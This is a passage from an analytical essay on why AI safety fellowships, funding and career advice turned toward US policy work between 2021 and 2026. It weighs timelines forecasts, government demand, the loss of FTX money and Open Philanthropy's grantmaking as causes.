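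The grant to Horizon is the best evidence for the timelines explanation. It was four times the budget for the first 15 fellows, and the foundation probably approved it after both of the 2022 forecast updates but before ChatGPT, the Senate hearing or the federal hiring surge. The foundation's available assets fell by about half that year, so the programme had evidently become a priority. Cotra had just more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036.

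But Open Philanthropy was expanding nearly all its work in this area. Its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Horizon also needed money to become an independent organisation, regardless of what anyone at the foundation thought about timelines.

### The case for demand

A fellowship takes about a year to set up, so a funder who waits until Congress asks for advisers will supply them late. The commission had been working since 2018, and anyone who followed it could have foreseen that the government would want technical staff. On this view, Open Philanthropy started early because it expected the demand.

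Berger's 2024 review partly supports the idea that Open Philanthropy was preparing for a political opening. Berger says that many of the foundation's grantees had worked on AI for years and were ready when the policy debate began. But he also says that the degree of public interest surprised the foundation, though the technical developments behind it did not. Open Philanthropy seems to have foreseen the technology better than the politics, which counts against the idea.

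The demand explanation is more convincing for the growth after 2022. Shorter timelines could explain why an AI safety donor expanded in 2023, but they don't easily explain why AAAS and TechCongress made exceptions to their usual practice to create AI fellowships.

The dates alone cannot rule out either explanation, because a funder may have acted for reasons that left no public record. A funder whose programme came before the forecasts may have already updated its views privately, and one whose programme came before the government's requests may have expected them.

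### Why 2023 cannot separate them

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, and they shortened forecasts and drew Congress's attention at the same time. Anyone who moved into policy in the summer of 2023 had both reasons to do so. There are also few decisions to compare, because 80,000 Hours has swapped the order of the two careers only twice and one funder made most of the early decisions about fellowships.

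The two causes can also strengthen each other. Suppose that policy work succeeds if and only if the government is willing to act and advanced AI arrives by 2036. Suppose also that the chance of a willing government rises from 10% to 30%, which are invented figures, and the chance of advanced AI by 2036 rises from 15% to 35%, as Cotra's estimate did. If the two are independent, the chance that the work succeeds rises from 1.5% to 10.5%.

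| | 15% chance of AI by 2036 | 35% chance of AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that government acts | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 30% chance that government acts | 4.5% | 10.5% |

The chance of a payoff rises by nine percentage points. A more willing government alone would have added three points, and shorter timelines alone would have added two. The other four appear only when both change, so they can't be credited to either cause alone. Someone who moved into policy in 2023 might not have done so if only one of the changes had happened.

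Political openings also create urgency. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of Open Philanthropy's influence, told Politico of a sense in Washington that Congress would consider AI once and then lose interest. Someone who believed that would have hurried to Washington even if they thought advanced AI was 50 years away.

### Grants and the loss of FTX money

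A change in funding could explain the turn without either cause. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Through the FTX Future Fund, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to work on catastrophic risks. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss of expected funding at several hundred million dollars a year.

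The collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to expand. It had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and without that money its estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half. The foundation usually assumes that when funding for a field falls by 1%, an extra dollar does about 1% more good. By that rule, its grants would do more than twice as much good as before.

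But this was a reason to fund all work on catastrophic risks, including technical research and pandemic prevention. It also had little immediate effect on grants. The foundation lifted a pause on new commitments in this area early in 2023, but that year it mostly added staff.

A shortage of money for technical research could have pushed people towards policy more directly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* examined Open Philanthropy's public grants, excluding those for testing and benchmarking models. The remaining technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analysis projected $10.8 million for 2024.

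The fall was probably smaller than that. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports about $50 million for technical research in 2024, including roughly $25 million for benchmarks for AI agents. That leaves about $25 million for other technical research, a fall of around 60% from 2022 rather than 83%. Yearly totals also exaggerate the swings, because the foundation often covers several years with one large grant.

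Berger blamed the slow spending on trouble hiring senior staff and on disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He later thought the foundation should have expanded this work sooner. A researcher who could not get a technical grant in 2024 had good reason to consider policy, regardless of their views on timelines or Washington. Meanwhile, the US and British governments were using some of the new benchmarks, so part of the technical budget paid for work that could also count as technical governance.

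No one appears to have published yearly totals for Open Philanthropy's governance grants. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* found that the organization's AI grants of all kinds grew by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, adjusted for inflation, but the totals varied so much from year to year that the trend was statistically uncertain.

The biggest known governance grants came early. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, although CSET works on other technologies too. Later grants for the first policy fellows, Horizon, and RAND's work on AI come to about $20 million. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records another $11.5 million granted to that institute in 2025, over two years. This list is incomplete, but it shows that Open Philanthropy had committed a very large sum to policy work in Washington before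 the forecasts changed or ChatGPT came out.

### A field with something to propose

Open Philanthropy was unsure in its early years what to ask governments for. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance programme, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation therefore supported academic research, new institutions and the training of people who might work out the answers.

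The funder's uncertainty about which policies to promote explains the form of the 2021 fellowship better than either timelines or demand. A funder that wanted a particular bill passed would hire lobbyists, but one that does not yet know which bill it wants can still place capable people in think tanks and government offices. Most of the AI fellows in the first cohort went to think tanks.

By spring 2023 Muehlhauser had published 12 tentative policy ideas, which Open Philanthropy announced in a newsletter. In 2024 his team made its first open call for governance proposals, covering six subjects. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved policy back into first place, citing the growth of technical governance as one reason. The timing of that move fits the new proposals better than the forecasts, since most of the change in forecasts had happened by spring 2023.

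The growth of the field overlapped with the other causes, though. Better language models gave testers something to test, and the export controls of October 2022 gave chip specialists a rule to improve. Earlier grants had funded some of the people who developed the proposals. Berger estimated that worthwhile funding opportunities in catastrophic risks had grown by around 50% a year because more people were working on them.

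### What funders and founders say

Berger's 2024 review is the fullest first-hand account of why the main funder planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Berger cites the loss of FTX money and the fall in the funder's own assets. He also points to new legislation, international meetings and the AI safety institutes in the US, Britain and Japan as signs that policy work had become more promising. He adds that rapid advances had led him to expect AI to have more transformative effects.

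The review therefore partly supports each explanation. Berger says he expected AI to have larger effects, which is not quite the same as expecting it sooner. He was also explaining a choice between catastrophic risks and global health, so his reasons do not show why anyone would prefer policy to technical research.

The dates weaken his account further. The foundation decided in autumn 2022 to review how it divided its money. In 2023, Berger attributed this decision to the fall in assets and the growing ability of the foundation's longtermist programmes to use more funding. ChatGPT may have influenced the outcome of the review, but it probably did not prompt the review.

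People who run fellowships talk mostly about a shortage of expertise. Zwetsloot describes a hiring problem that he noticed in 2019. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in its January 2026 job advertisement that policymakers need expertise in new technologies and that such expertise is "sorely lacking". It calls the work urgent but gives no date for advanced AI. Craig Mundie, who proposed the AAAS cohort, talked about legislation.

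These accounts favour demand, and Zwetsloot's fits the dates well. But Horizon had a reason to avoid talking about timelines after 2023, when critics accused its backers of distracting Congress with distant catastrophes. It is much easier to convince a Senate office that government lacks experts than that AI may soon escape our control.

### One funder behind several records

Open Philanthropy launched Horizon's fellowship, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and employed Cotra when she made her forecasts. Its 2022 grants to 80,000 Hours included money for marketing, which would have brought more readers to the rankings and job board. If the advice, fellowships and vacancies all turned towards policy, Open Philanthropy's decisions could account for much of the change.

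The evidence of government demand is not fully independent either. Berger wrote that the foundation's grantees had contributed to the 2023 executive order and to Britain's AI Safety Summit. He thought policymakers would have been slower to act without the foundation's earlier work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which the foundation funds, studied shortages of AI security staff across the federal government in 2025. AI safety donors therefore fund some of the experts and some of the research that documents the government's need for them. Such donors also funded some of the evidence on forecasts, since the FTX Future Fund gave AI Impacts $250,000 for its survey of researchers.

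Without Open Philanthropy and the organisations it supports, the table would show few early moves into policy. It would still include AAAS, TechCongress and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which all created their AI cohorts in 2023 or 2024. The more independent evidence therefore favours demand, but it covers only the later growth.

The records did not change together, however, despite the shared funder. 80,000 Hours ranked policy first almost three years before Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship. In January 2022 Good Ventures paid for the first policy fellows, and two months later 80,000 Hours moved policy down to second place. If the foundation had dictated the advice, the ranking should have moved the other way.

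The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving, now depends less on one couple's fortune. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes, over twice as much as the year before, though the same staff still advise on the grants.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, federal demand fell while 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy both thought that advanced AI was getting closer. In January, Trump revoked the order behind the hiring surge and froze hiring. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025), an Associated Press story from March, reported that he had also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, a decades-old route into government for future leaders. The government had dismissed hundreds of the fellows or put them on leave.

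Career advice changed in response to forecasts of when AGI would arrive. 80,000 Hours decided that spring to concentrate on AGI because it might arrive by 2030, and continued to rank policy above technical research.

Applications to Horizon more than tripled in 2025, even as federal hiring fell. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) chose 29 fellows that year from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. IAPS gives no figure for the previous year, so this shows strong interest but not growth. This level of interest is hard to explain if people were responding to federal vacancies, but it does not prove that they were responding to AI timelines. The federal cuts also closed other ways into government and left many able people looking for work, which may have led more of them to apply.

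Cohort sizes are a weaker test because cohorts are small and depend on staff and budgets. The Horizon cohort chosen in 2025 had eight more fellows than the previous one. TechCongress, which has little AI safety funding, placed 15 fellows in 2026 after 14 in 2025, though it had hoped for 20. Under the timelines explanation, Horizon should grow faster than TechCongress. But the date Metaculus forecast for general AI was moving later while Horizon chose its fellows, and the hiring freeze did not stop congressional offices from taking them.

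Open Philanthropy's response is more informative because the foundation saw both changes at once. In March 2025 Berger wrote that timelines had "seemingly shortened" and that governments had shown less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, and the Senate's AI forums had not led to any significant legislation. Berger called progress on policy disappointing and technical research increasingly fruitful. The foundation then offered at least $40 million for technical projects over the next few months. It still funded policy that year, with the $11.5 million grant to IAPS, but its new push was in technical work.

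This is the clearest evidence that shorter timelines do not by themselves favour policy. Shorter timelines made the foundation want to do more about AI, but where the extra money went depended partly on what it thought was likely to work. In 2023 political interest made policy look promising. By early 2025 that interest had weakened, and technical research looked better.

The pattern continued on a larger scale in 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The first reason given for the urgency is that many experts, and the head of the programme, now expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. These totals do not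 list policy as a category, so they show that timelines affected the size of the budget but not that timelines favoured policy.

Policy work was expanding again too. Coefficient Giving had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. At the start of 2026, the research centre GovAI expected more demand for its work and planned a larger presence in the city, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also planned to adapt its training programmes to careers outside research and policy.

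By the second half of 2026 the two explanations were again hard to separate, because the government had begun to seek early access to leading models and forecasts shortened sharply in November. These forecasts came too late to affect Horizon's 2027 cohort much. If the next round follows the usual calendar, it will open in mid-2027, after the new Congress has had several months to hire its own advisers.
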